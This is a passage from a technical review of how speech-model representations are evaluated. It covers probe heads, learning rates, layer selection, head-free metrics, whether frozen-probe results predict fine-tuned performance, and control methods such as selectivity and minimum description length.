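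Layer weights are an unreliable guide to which layers are useful, so Zaiem and colleagues also tested the effect of the shift directly. They fixed the weights that one head had learned and trained the other head on top. Averaged over four models, the emotion results were:

| Head | Layer weights from the linear head | Layer weights from ECAPA-TDNN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 68.6% | 73.4% |

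Most of the gain requires both the stronger head and the different layers. The earlier layers contain information about emotion that ECAPA-TDNN can use and the linear head can't. Anyone who chose layers for ECAPA-TDNN by their linear probe accuracy would therefore choose the wrong ones for this task.

### One head, two learning rates

Training settings can reverse a ranking of models even when the head stays the same. In their 2024 evaluation, Yang and colleagues trained SUPERB's linear speaker identification head at several learning rates, which set the size of each training step.

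| Model | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 (default) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | Training failed | 74.28% | 75.18% | 66.72% |
| HuBERT Base | 81.42% | 81.01% | 70.09% | 67.37% |

Wav2vec 2.0 Base leads HuBERT Base by five points at a rate of 0.001 but trails it by almost seven at 0.01. The two score nearly the same at the default rate. The fairest of these comparisons uses each model's own best rate, and HuBERT Base wins it by six points.

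The size of a model's vectors could explain part of this. Suppose that a linear head computes outputs $z = Wh$ and that $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$. One step of plain gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$ changes $W$ by $-\eta\, g h^\top$, and so changes the outputs for the same recording by

$$\Delta z = -\eta\, \lVert h \rVert^2 g$$

If one model's vectors are half as long as another's, the classifier trained on them needs four times the learning rate to progress equally fast. Optimisers that rescale the gradients reduce this effect but don't remove it. With a fixed learning rate and number of steps, one classifier can therefore end up well trained and the other undertrained, even when both models contain equally accessible information.

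Small differences between models may also be due to chance. In SUPERB's speaker verification task, the Large versions of wav2vec 2.0, data2vec and HuBERT score 5.65%, 5.73% and 5.99%. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference between data2vec and either of the other two. They advise against ranking models this close without further tests.

### How large should a head be?

As with probes, a large head may learn the task by itself. If every model is tested with the same small head, better results should reflect a better representation. *From Objectives to Applications* (2026), a review of audio models, gives this as the reason linear classifiers on frozen models are still so common. Small heads also take little compute to train.

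Zaiem and colleagues object that such a benchmark measures only what a simple head can extract. For a model $\phi$ and a family of heads $F$, it reports

$$\min_{f \in F} E(f \circ \phi),$$

where $E$ is the error rate on the test set. Someone who wants the best system within a computing budget would instead want the minimum over all families of heads that fit the budget. Nobody can compute that, because it would require training every possible head on every model. The learning-rate results add a further problem: in practice, training may not even reach the minimum within one family.

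They also argue that small heads favour large models, and that benchmarks may therefore have encouraged developers to build bigger models than necessary. Their evidence is strongest for the tasks where the first head is linear. In intent classification, the average gap between Base and Large versions shrinks from 14.2 points with the linear head to 3.3 with the BiLSTM. In emotion recognition, all four Large models outperform their Base versions with the linear head, but only WavLM Large does with ECAPA-TDNN.

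The emotion result doesn't hold for the heads that Peng and colleagues tested. Base and Large rank in the same order within each family whether the head is linear or one of the two attention-based ones. The claim also fails for speaker verification, where the Base models do better than the Large ones in most comparisons with the x-vector head.

Stronger heads might overfit their training data. Zaiem and colleagues checked this by testing speaker heads trained on VoxCeleb on recordings of Chinese celebrities, without further training. ECAPA-TDNN, the stronger head, still did better on these unfamiliar recordings, with an average EER of 17.3% compared with 19.3% for the x-vector head. Both did badly on pairs that included singing, with EERs of 34.5% for ECAPA-TDNN and 40.7% for the x-vector head.

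A classifier's size may matter less than whether its layers suit the input. Aldeneh and colleagues removed most of ECAPA-TDNN, including the layers that process individual frames, and kept little more than the mean and standard deviation over time. This cut the classifier from 8 million parameters to 199,000. The equal error rate fell for all six pre-trained models, for instance from 3.14% to 2.34% for HuBERT Large and from 6.35% to 2.63% for wav2vec 2.0 Large. For a plain spectrogram it rose from 8.78% to 10.74%. ECAPA-TDNN was designed for spectrograms, which need that processing, whereas a transformer has already combined information from across the recording. With a transformer's output, the extra layers only make training harder, as Peng and colleagues also suggest.

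Pooling, which combines many frames into one vector, can matter as much as size. In general audio, *Unmute the Patch Tokens* (2025) tested six models on 13 datasets and found that linear probes give misleading results when a whole recording is compressed into one vector, because short, scattered sounds get lost. A probe that pools information separately for each class did better. *Revisiting Audio-language Pretraining for Learning General-purpose Audio Representation* (2025) replaced plain averaging with learned attention and found that models trained to write captions gained more than models trained with a contrastive objective. Averaging should do less harm when recognizing speakers than when detecting brief sounds.

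A linear head works well for plotting layer-wise curves. To choose a model for a product, however, it makes more sense to test the candidates with the head the product will use, tune the learning rate for each, and run a spectrogram through the same head as a baseline.

Benchmark practice has only partly changed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings hold only for their own heads, but they considered it computationally infeasible to test several heads per task. *ML-SUPERB 2.0* (2024), a multilingual benchmark, cites unstable rankings as a problem and adds larger heads and fine-tuning. *An Exploration of Mamba for Speech Self-Supervised Models* (2025) still follows SUPERB's default settings on four tasks, including phone recognition and speaker identification. *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* (2026) also uses SUPERB's weighted sum of frozen layers to test Arabic speech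 recognition. For general audio, *BAT* (2026) proposes a new multi-layer probe as an alternative to fine-tuning. *The Interspeech 2026 Audio Encoder Capability Challenge for Large Audio Language Models* (2026) used much larger heads, scoring audio models through language models trained on top of them.

### Scores that need no head

One way to avoid choosing a head is to score the vectors directly. An ABX test does this with three pieces of speech. A and X contain the same sounds and B contains different ones, and the model makes an error if X's vectors are closer to B's than to A's. Zaiem and colleagues ran 10,000 such tests on spontaneous English and compared the error rates with speech recognition results from ContextNet on the same corpus. The Spearman correlation was 0.48. HuBERT Large had the best ABX score but came seventh in speech recognition.

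For speaker verification, one study scored each pair of recordings by the similarity of the model's own vectors, with more weight on early layers. The resulting error rates had a Spearman correlation of −0.02 with the ECAPA-TDNN results, and the study concluded that researchers should drop this scoring method.

That conclusion may be too harsh, because it depends heavily on the disputed score of HuBERT Large, which is first in the direct test and last with ECAPA-TDNN. Peng and colleagues report ECAPA-TDNN results for eight of the same nine models. For those eight, the direct test has a rank correlation of 0.79 with their results and −0.10 with the original ECAPA-TDNN results. The direct test may have ranked the models reasonably well but been compared with unreliable results.

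Direct comparison still can't replace a trained head in a working system. When Aldeneh and colleagues compared VoxCeleb1 recordings directly, using the mean and standard deviation of their WavLM Large vectors, the EER was 23.0%. With their small trained head, it was 1.56%. Direct comparison gave an EER of 2.5% on LibriSpeech, so its accuracy depends heavily on the type of recording. VoxCeleb's varied rooms and microphones probably affect the raw distances, and a trained head can learn to ignore that variation.

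Effective rank, the label-free measure of how many directions the vectors spread over, needs no head either. If $p_i$ is the $i$-th singular value of a matrix of vectors, divided by the sum of all of them, the effective rank is

$$\exp\!\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

*RankMe* (2022) proposed the rank of a model's embeddings as a quality score for image models. *Towards Automatic Assessment of Self-Supervised Speech Models using Rank* applied it to checkpoints from nine training runs of HuBERT. Within a given layer, Kendall's $\tau$ between rank and performance was 0.43 to 0.67 for phone recognition on LibriSpeech and 0.41 to 0.73 for speaker identification. A $\tau$ of 0.64 means that the two measures put 82% of checkpoint pairs in the same order. But rank and performance both rise during training, so part of the agreement shows only that later checkpoints are better than earlier ones.

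Comparing separately trained models is more demanding. In *Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance*, Whetten, Maison and colleagues (2025) trained 30 models with different batch sizes and different amounts of masked audio. The effective rank a quarter of the way through training had a correlation of −0.90 with the final word error rate on LibriSpeech, so models with a higher rank tended to make fewer errors. For speaker verification, the correlation with the final error rate was +0.32 for this early rank and +0.58 for the rank at the end of training. Models with a higher rank tended to be worse at recognising speakers, so choosing the one with the highest rank for this task would have been misguided. However, about 90% of the models had speaker error rates within one percentage point of each other, which makes them hard to order by any method.

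## Does probe accuracy predict results after fine-tuning?

Developers often fine-tune a speech model, instead of leaving it frozen, to get the best results on a task. Fine-tuning changes the vectors that the probe measured, so probing results can guide the choice of a model or layer only if the differences they show still matter after fine-tuning.

The evidence is mixed, and most of it comes from tasks other than speaker recognition and phone classification. One study reports both frozen and fine-tuned speaker recognition results for four models. Another covers both speakers and phones, and follows a single HuBERT model through fine-tuning. The remaining speech results mostly concern speech recognition, emotion and spoken commands. The most direct test predicts fine-tuned scores from probe scores across 25 models, but it uses text. The best-known evidence against such predictions comes from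 images.

### How fine-tuning changes the layers

Fine-tuning trains the weights $\theta$ of the model $f$, which start at $\theta_0$, along with the head $g$. If $L$ is the loss on the training data, then

$$\min_{g,\,\theta} L(g \circ f_\theta) \;\le\; \min_{g} L(g \circ f_{\theta_0}),$$

because keeping the weights at $\theta_0$ is one of the options. A fine-tuned model can therefore fit the training data at least as well as a frozen one. But some models may gain much more than others, so a model that starts behind can finish ahead.

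One reason for unequal gains is that fine-tuning can make information that a linear probe misses readable. Suppose a speech sound is present whenever some value $h$ in a vector is far from zero in either direction, say $|h| > 1$. A linear probe on $h$ has only one threshold, so it gets one of the two sides wrong. A fine-tuned layer can fix this with just two ReLU units, since $\max(0,h) + \max(0,-h) = |h|$, and one threshold on $|h|$ is enough.

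Fine-tuning also changes some layers far more than others. *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* (Pasad, Chou and Livescu, 2021) used CCA similarity to compare each layer of wav2vec 2.0 before and after fine-tuning for speech recognition, and found that the last layers changed most. In the pre-trained model, these layers become more similar to the convolutional output again, as if they were reconstructing the input. After fine-tuning, they become less and less similar to it. In the 24-layer version, fine-tuning also made layers 19 to 24 more informative about words, though not always about phones. A late layer's low probe score before fine-tuning is therefore a poor predictor of what that layer will contain afterwards.

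Fine-tuning for one property can make another harder to recover from the model's representations. In *Speech-FT*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned HuBERT Base on one task at a time, discarded the task head, then froze the model and trained new SUPERB heads on it. The phone test used LibriSpeech, and the speaker test used VoxCeleb1.

| Fine-tuning task | Phone error rate | Speaker identification |
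| --- | --- | --- |
| None (pre-trained only) | 5.17% | 81.86% |
| Phone recognition, LibriSpeech | 2.21% | 75.60% |
| Speaker identification, VoxCeleb1 | 29.08% | 87.75% |
| Phone classification, TIMIT | 10.34% | 66.34% |
| Speaker identification, LibriSpeech | 14.18% | 75.52% |
| Speech recognition, LibriSpeech | 5.35% | 72.14% |

Fine-tuning on the test's own task and corpus cut phone errors by 57% and speaker errors by 32%. But training on VoxCeleb1 speakers multiplied the phone error rate by more than five. Some of the phone information may remain in a form that SUPERB's linear head can't use.

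The last three rows are more surprising. Fine-tuning for phone classification on TIMIT doubled the phone error rate on LibriSpeech, and fine-tuning on ten hours of LibriSpeech speakers made VoxCeleb1 speakers harder to identify. The corpus matters as well as the property, so even a probe for the right property may not predict how well a fine-tuned model does on recordings from another corpus.

Lin and colleagues avoided these losses by averaging the weights of the two models, with 75% from the original and 25% from the fine-tuned one. When the fine-tuning task was speech recognition on recorded talks, the averaged model beat the original on both tests, with a phone error rate of 3.94% and a speaker accuracy of 84.11%.

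### What a fair comparison holds constant

To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, an experimenter should change only whether training updates the pre-trained weights. Both conditions need the same pre-trained checkpoint, the same head with input from the same layers, and the same training and test data. Each also needs its own well-chosen learning rate and several training runs.

The amount of labelled data matters because fine-tuning adjusts far more weights than a probe does. In an extreme case from image recognition, *Masked Siamese Networks for Label-Efficient Learning* (2022) reports that with very few labelled images per class, fine-tuning just the last block of the largest model overfitted so badly that accuracy was no better than guessing. A linear classifier on the frozen model worked better.

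### Speaker verification before and after fine-tuning

Wang, Boumadane and Heba (2021), in *A Fine-tuned Wav2vec 2.0/HuBERT Benchmark for Speech Emotion Recognition, Speaker Verification*, compared partial fine-tuning, which trains the transformer layers but keeps the convolutional blocks frozen, with full fine-tuning, which trains the whole model. They took the frozen-model results for speakers and emotion from SUPERB. The emotion results below are for speakers absent from the training data.

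| Model | Speaker EER: frozen | Partial | Full | Emotion accuracy: frozen | Partial | Full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 6.02% | 3.15% | 2.77% | 63.43% | 70.21% | 70.75% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 5.65% | 3.85% | 3.42% | 65.64% | 70.99% | 70.96% |
| HuBERT Base | 5.11% | 3.13% | 2.84% | 64.92% | 69.68% | 69.83% |
| HuBERT Large | 5.98% | 3.21% | 2.86% | 67.62% | 73.01% | 72.31% |

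For speaker verification, fine-tuning greatly changes the order of the four models. Wav2vec 2.0 Base is the worst when frozen and the best after full fine-tuning, while wav2vec 2.0 Large drops from second place to last. The rank correlation with the frozen results is −0.4 for full fine-tuning and 0.2 for partial fine-tuning.

Much of this reordering could have other causes. Wang and colleagues averaged the model's output over time, trained a linear classifier to identify speakers, and compared test recordings by the angle between their averaged vectors, whereas SUPERB uses an x-vector head. Changing the head alone can reorder frozen models. Three of the fully fine-tuned models are also within 0.09 percentage points of each other, on a test set with only 40 speakers. The clearest reversal is between the two wav2vec 2.0 models, where Large leads by 0.37 points when frozen and trails by 0.65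 after full fine-tuning.

The other tasks in the study suggest that the choice of head matters. For emotion, SUPERB's head is also a linear classifier on averaged vectors, and the order hardly changes. HuBERT Large stays first, wav2vec 2.0 Large stays second, and the two Base models swap places (rank correlation 0.8). For spoken commands to a home assistant, the researchers trained the frozen systems themselves, with the same type of decoder as the fine-tuned ones. The order is identical in all three conditions, though with only four models, two unrelated rankings would be identical one time in 24. The gap between the best and worst models shrinks from 70.5 points to 3.6 after full fine-tuning. Most of the original gap arose because training on the frozen wav2vec 2.0 Large failed to converge.

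Full fine-tuning outperformed partial fine-tuning for speaker verification in six of seven comparisons, some of which used models already fine-tuned for speech recognition. For emotion recognition, partial fine-tuning usually did better and gave the best score. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of data, since the emotion corpus has 12 hours of speech and the speaker corpus, VoxCeleb1, has 351.

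The versions first trained on speech recognition also allow a rough test of probing. In the single-frame probes by Shen and colleagues, this training made speakers harder to identify from the late layers of wav2vec 2.0 Base, so one would expect it to hurt speaker verification too. After full fine-tuning, the equal error rate was indeed higher with the training than without it, at 4.46% versus 2.77% for wav2vec 2.0 Base and 4.27% versus 3.42% for wav2vec 2.0 Large. In HuBERT Large, however, the training lowered the error rate from 2.86% to 2.36%, the best result in the study. Lin and colleagues had found that speech recognition training made speaker identification on HuBERT Base less accurate, so someone relying on that result would have rejected the best model.

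### Thirty models on speech recognition

The 30 models from Whetten and colleagues provide a much larger sample for speech recognition. The researchers tested them on LibriSpeech both frozen and fine-tuned, and the effective rank of the vectors correlated almost equally well with the word error rate in both conditions. They don't report the correlation between the frozen and fine-tuned error rates, but the published numbers set a lower limit on it. If effective rank has a correlation of $r_1$ with the frozen error rate and $r_2$ with the fine-tuned one, then the correlation $r_{12}$ between the two error rates satisfies

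$$r_{12} \;\ge\; r_1 r_2 - \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}.$$

For early checkpoints of the models, $r_1 = -0.931$ and $r_2 = -0.962$, so the correlation between frozen and fine-tuned results must be at least 0.80. The final error rates have correlations of −0.903 and −0.905 with early effective rank, which lowers that minimum to 0.63. Models that did well when frozen therefore tended to do well after fine-tuning, even though the two conditions used different heads.

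Whetten and colleagues provide the best evidence in speech that results from frozen models carry over to fine-tuned ones, but their test conditions were favourable. All 30 models share one architecture, and their pre-training data and the test recordings both came from LibriSpeech. The frozen systems also used a trained speech recognition head, which can extract more information than a linear phone probe. They tested speaker verification only on frozen models.

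### Using layer analysis to prepare a model for fine-tuning

Probing might show which layers to keep, replace or adapt, even if it can't rank models reliably. The last layers of wav2vec 2.0 Base contain little phone and word information and change a lot during fine-tuning, so Pasad and colleagues suspected that the pre-trained weights in those layers were a bad starting point for speech recognition. To test this, they reset the top one to three layers to random values before fine-tuning, choosing how many to reset on a development set.

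| Labelled speech | Layers reset | Word error rate, clean test set | Word error rate, harder test set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 3 | 49.0% → 44.1% | 56.7% → 51.8% |
| 1 hour | 1 | 20.3% → 19.8% | 29.8% → 29.3% |
| 10 hours | 1 | 11.3% → 10.9% | 20.6% → 19.4% |

Resetting the unsuitable layers lowered the word error rate by almost five points on both test sets when fine-tuning used ten minutes of labelled speech. With more data, fine-tuning can repair those layers without a reset, and most of the gains are half a point or less, which could come from variation between training runs. The ten-minute result is a practical success for layer analysis, but the experiment didn't test whether resetting other layers would also have helped.

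For speaker identification, Stuhlmann and Saxer used an automatic search to find how many of a model's 24 layers to keep when fine-tuning. They compared the results with each layer's speaker correlation before fine-tuning. The correlation peaks in layers 1 to 5 in both wav2vec 2.0 Large and its multilingual relative XLS-R, and the search kept seven layers of the former and three of the latter. In Whisper, the correlation peaks at layer 13, and the search kept 16 layers.

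The layer analysis gave roughly the right depth for all three models. But Stuhlmann and Saxer don't report the accuracy of the shortened models, so we can't tell how much the search improved accuracy or whether a few layers more or fewer would have worked equally well. We can't rank the full-depth models by accuracy either, because the researchers aimed for about 90% with each.

They also analysed the layers again after fine-tuning, using speakers outside the fine-tuning data. In Whisper, the speaker correlation was lower than before from layer 5 onward, although the model identified the 110 speakers in that data with 87% accuracy. They suggest the fine-tuning set was too small. A model can evidently become better at identifying a fixed list of speakers while its vectors separate other speakers less well.

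In the thesis, Pasad tried to use layer analysis with LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix $W$ frozen and learns a small correction,

$$W' = W + AB,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices with few entries. The question was which layers of HuBERT Base need such a correction. When every layer had one, only the last three layers changed much, which suggests placing the corrections there. But for classifying the purpose of utterances in a dialogue, the best set of four was layers 1, 7, 11 and 12. Its score of 75.7 slightly exceeded both the 75.5 for corrections in all layers and the 74.8 for ordinary fine-tuning. Pasad tried all 495 sets of four and reports the best one on the same development set, so these small leads may be due to the search. Layer 1 may help the model adapt to unfamiliar recordings, which an analysis of linguistic content wouldn't reveal.

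Fine-tuning can also change which layers a head should use. *VARAN* (Diatlova, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) compared heads that take only the last layer as input with heads that take a weighted sum of layers. The table shows word error rates on GigaSpeech, a corpus of varied English recordings.

| Model | Fine-tuned: last layer | Fine-tuned: weighted sum | LoRA: last layer | LoRA: weighted sum |
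| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| data2vec Base | 33.53% | 79.20% | 37.92% | 42.39% |
| data2vec Large | 27.70% | 63.31% | 27.12% | 34.39% |
| WavLM Base | 50.73% | 67.35% | 48.70% | 52.56% |
| WavLM Large | 31.62% | 26.70% | 32.92% | 32.32% |

Unlike in most results with frozen models, the last layer performs best for three of the four models, and its advantage is much larger with ordinary fine-tuning than with LoRA. Diatlova and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning may concentrate useful knowledge in the last layer, while LoRA preserves more of the original arrangement. Training problems probably contribute too. A weighted sum can reproduce the last layer by giving it all the weight, so missing information can't explain why the weighted sum has an error rate of 79.20% when the last layer has one of 33.53%.

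Emotion recognition gave a different result. On one of the two emotion corpora, the weighted sum raised accuracy from 39% to 73% for data2vec Large and from 46% to 73% for WavLM Large, even with ordinary fine-tuning. So earlier layers can remain important after fine-tuning, depending on the task. The study didn't include phone or speaker tasks.

In *BabAR*, Lavechin, Bergelson and Levy (2026) fine-tuned six speech models with the same head to recognise the phones young children produce, and trained each model five times. BabyHuBERT, which was pre-trained on recordings of children's daily lives in several languages, had a phone error rate of 46.2%. WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, which were pre-trained on English audiobooks, had error rates of 55.6% and 57.5%. The standard deviation between runs was at most about 0.6 points, so chance variation in training does not explain BabyHuBERT's lead. Lavechin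 and colleagues have no results for the frozen models. Probing all six for phones, in both adult and child speech, would directly test whether probe accuracy predicts their ranking after fine-tuning.

### Predicting fine-tuned scores of text models

Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022), in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, ran that kind of test on text. They probed all 12 layers of 25 language models for seven properties, such as the tense of a sentence or whether its subject is plural. This gave 84 probe accuracies per model. They also fine-tuned every model on six tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and tried to predict each fine-tuned score from three probe accuracies:

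$$\hat A = \theta_0 + \theta_1 S_1 + \theta_2 S_2 + \theta_3 S_3$$

Here $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ might be the accuracies for plural subjects in layer 2, tense in layer 8 and swapped clauses in layer 9. The regression chooses the four coefficients that minimise the squared prediction errors. The researchers fitted it on four fifths of the models and tested it on the rest, rotating until every model had been in the test group. They then compared the typical error (the root mean squared error, RMSE) with that of a regression on random numbers:

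$$\text{reduction} = \frac{\mathrm{RMSE}_{\text{random}} - \mathrm{RMSE}_{\text{probes}}}{\mathrm{RMSE}_{\text{random}}}$$

With the best three probes for each task, the reduction was between 42% and 81%. Probing also takes much less computing time. Fine-tuning on the six tasks took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, while all the probes together took 0.7 hours on a graphics processor and 1.3 hours on an ordinary processor.

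The search for the best three probes inflates these results. Zhu and colleagues tried all 95,284 ways to choose three of 84 accuracies, but did no similar search for the random baseline. By a rough calculation, the best of 84 columns of pure noise would typically explain about a quarter of the variance in 25 scores by luck. If two more columns each explain a quarter of what remains, the unexplained share is $0.75^3 \approx 0.42$, and the typical error falls by $1 - \sqrt{0.42} \approx 35\%$. The 42% reduction in error for textual entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another) is therefore not very impressive, but the reductions of 73% to 81% for four other tasks are well beyond what such a search would produce from noise.

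Using all 12 layers for a single property avoids this search, and the reduction then averages 38% to 43% across the six tasks, depending on the property. But the baseline is much weaker here. If the scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, a regression of $n$ scores on $p$ random features has an expected error on new models of about

$$\sigma \sqrt{\frac{n+1}{n} \cdot \frac{n-2}{n-p-2}}.$$

With $n = 20$ and $p = 12$, the baseline is $1.77\sigma$. Reducing it by 40% gives $1.06\sigma$, which is no better than predicting the average score for every model ($1.02\sigma$). With three features the baseline is only $1.12\sigma$, so the three-probe results don't have this problem.

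The 25 models are also far from independent. Only five are originals, and the other 20 are copies of four of them that were damaged when the researchers trained the copies on scrambled text for 500 to 6,000 steps. Damage lowers both probe accuracy and fine-tuned performance, so part of the success may come from detecting how damaged a copy is, which is easier than choosing between undamaged models. A copy in the test group can also have near-duplicates in the training group.

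Zhu and colleagues tested whether a classifier could identify which original model a copy came from, using the copy's probe accuracies. The classifier was right at most 8% of the time, and they concluded that the copies are sufficiently distinct. But always answering "RoBERTa" would have scored 24%. Scoring so far below that suggests a problem with the test. For example, if most copies of one model were in the same test group, the classifier would have had few examples of that model in training.

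Probe accuracy for sentence structure in layer 1 helped to explain the scores on all six tasks, although early layers usually contain less of this information than later ones. A probe is useful for prediction if its accuracy differs between good and bad models. If every model scores 90% in layer 8 but between 55% and 75% in layer 1, only layer 1 can help to rank them. Similarly, Whetten and colleagues found that their measures predicted speech recognition performance best in the first and last layers, although the middle layers are the most useful for the task. Plotting one model's probe accuracy by layer therefore can't show which layer to use for comparing models.

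### Linear probes on image models

Linear probes can be a poor way to judge image models, because a large gap in probe accuracy can almost disappear after fine-tuning. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) pre-trained a network by hiding most of each image, usually 75%, and having a small second network, the decoder, reconstruct the missing pixels. They discarded the decoder after pre-training. A linear probe scored 65.5% on the model trained with a one-block decoder and 73.5% on the model trained with an eight-block decoder. After fine-tuning, the two models scored 84.8% and 84.9%.

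They explain that the last layers of such a model specialise in reconstruction, which helps little in recognising objects. A deeper decoder takes over the reconstruction, so the model's own last layers stay more abstract and are easier to probe. Fine-tuning can adapt the last layers whatever the decoder's depth, so depth then makes almost no difference.

Linear and fine-tuned results are weakly correlated in He and colleagues' table of design choices. Across its 19 different settings, the Pearson correlation is about 0.50 and the rank correlation 0.35, so their description of the results as "largely uncorrelated" is a little too strong. Large differences between probes often correspond to tiny differences after fine-tuning.

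The order of pre-training methods can also reverse after fine-tuning. The linear-probe results below are from *Stare at What You See* (2022) and the fine-tuning results are from He and colleagues, all for models of the same size.

| Method | Linear probe | Fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DINO | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| MoCo v3 | 76.7% | 83.2% |
| Masked autoencoder | 68.0% | 83.6% |
| BEiT | 56.7% | 83.2% |

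DINO has the best linear probe score but the worst score after fine-tuning. The spread in probe scores is 21.5 points, and it shrinks to 0.8 points after fine-tuning.

Later studies found the same pattern. *Improving Masked Autoencoders by Learning Where to Mask* (2023) reports a change in pre-training that raised the linear probing score from 63.7% to 66.7% but the fine-tuned score only from 83.26% to 83.32%. *Contrastive Masked Autoencoders are Stronger Vision Learners* (2022) describes a model that scores below MoCo v3 on linear probing but 3.8 points above it with a single block fine-tuned.

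Very little fine-tuning closes the gap. For the larger masked autoencoder of He and colleagues, training just the last block raised accuracy from 73.5% to 81.0%. In *From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (2025), training one block came within 2% of training them all. The representations already contained the useful information, in a form that a linear classifier couldn't use.

These image probes usually use only the last layer, where specialisation for the pre-training task does the most harm. Probing each layer of a speech model could find the same information in an earlier layer, so the image results may overstate the problem for speech. The closest parallel in speech is Mockingjay, which also learns by reconstruction. Fine-tuning tripled its lead over plain spectrogram features in phone classification.

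## Which controls does a speaker or phone probe need?

A speaker or phone probe needs a separate control for each of four problems. The probe may learn the task by itself, the property may already be easy to read from the input, or the labels may correlate with something else, such as the microphone. Any of these can produce a high score even if pre-training taught the model nothing about the property. The fourth problem is that a layer can score best by luck when an experimenter compares many layers on the same test data.

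### Random labels and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They worked with ELMo, a language model for text, and trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from 45 labels. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it fixed, so "cat" might have label 17 wherever it appears. These labels follow no linguistic pattern. A probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

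$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real labels}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{random labels}}$$

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One large hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One small hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer adds 0.1 points on the real labels and 21.6 on the random ones, which makes the high score of the probe with that layer weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, did little to reduce memorisation.

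Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A probe on ELMo's first layer is more accurate than one on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's accuracy may be higher because words are easier to recognise there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probe accuracy.

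Speaker probes need a different control task, which could give each recording session a random speaker name and test on other clips from the same sessions. Swapping names between speakers wouldn't work, because the names are arbitrary and the task would be exactly as easy as the real one. Labeling each recording at random wouldn't work either, because nothing in the training data would help with a new recording. Suppose a probe scores 95% with the real names and 85% with the random session names. Its selectivity is only 10 points, and it can evidently tell apart two sessions by the same person, so recording conditions may account for much of the 95%.

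*What do End-to-End Speech Models Learn about Speaker, Language and Channel Information?* (Chowdhury, Durrani and Ali, 2023) reports selectivity for four speech models, but some of the values are too high to be right. A probe trained to distinguish three types of recording channel from the 12-layer Mockingjay model had an accuracy of 96.55% and a selectivity of 83.76. That implies 12.8% accuracy on random labels, although guessing would give about 33%. If accuracy on random labels had been at chance, selectivity would have been about 63.

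Low selectivity can come from the representation rather than the probe, because a representation that makes words easy to recognise also makes random labels easier to predict. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports 74.48% accuracy on random labels for a type of probe that other tests had shown to learn little by itself.

### Description length

Accuracy ignores how much effort a probe needs. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure that effort as the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the vectors. In their online version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both sides train the same probe on everything sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block:

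$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B} \; \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{block } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{b-1}(y_j \mid h_j)}$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes, $B$ is the number of blocks, $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first block, and $q_{b-1}$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before block $b$, which gives the correct label $y_j$ a probability based on the vector $h_j$. Suppose there are 1,000 clips by 40 speakers. The first 100 labels take $\log_2 40 \approx 5.3$ bits each, or 532 in total. If the next 300 take 2 bits each and the last 600 take 1 bit each, the total is 1,732 bits. If the probe learns more slowly from another layer, the middle 300 labels might take 4 bits each. The total would then be 2,332 bits, even if both probes end up equally accurate.

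On ELMo's lowest layer, a probe was more accurate with random labels (96.3%) than with real ones (93.7%), but the description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels, was 302 kilobits for the random labels and 173 for the real ones. Description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten probe designs tested, whereas accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight of them.

This measure would suit the speaker probes of Chiu and colleagues, which were trained in a single pass through the data and so may have favoured layers that a probe can learn from quickly. But it doesn't protect against misleading labels. If every speaker has a different microphone, the probe can quickly learn to tell speakers apart by microphone, and the code will be short for that reason.

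### The case for the best probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for small probes. They treat probing as an estimate of the mutual information between a representation $h$ and a label $y$, for which any probe $q$ gives a lower bound:

$$I(y;h) \;\ge\; \mathrm{H}(y) - \mathrm{H}_q(y \mid h)$$

$\mathrm{H}(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the vector, and $\mathrm{H}_q(y \mid h)$ is the probe's expected loss in bits. With 40 equally common speakers, $\mathrm{H}(y)$ is 5.3 bits. If a linear probe has a loss of 1.3 bits, the vectors contain at least 4.0 bits about the speaker. If a larger probe has a loss of 0.5 bits, they contain at least 4.8 bits, and the linear probe's result was an underestimate. On this view, there is no difference between learning the task and finding the information.

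Another objection to control tasks is that their best solution is a lookup table. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that memorise badly, even though memorisation is part of knowing a language.

Pimentel and colleagues' argument is about how much information a layer contains, whereas layer-wise curves show how easily that information can be extracted. They acknowledge that ease of extraction still needs a rigorous definition. A small probe suits layer-wise curves, but a claim that a layer lacks some information should be tested with the strongest probe available.

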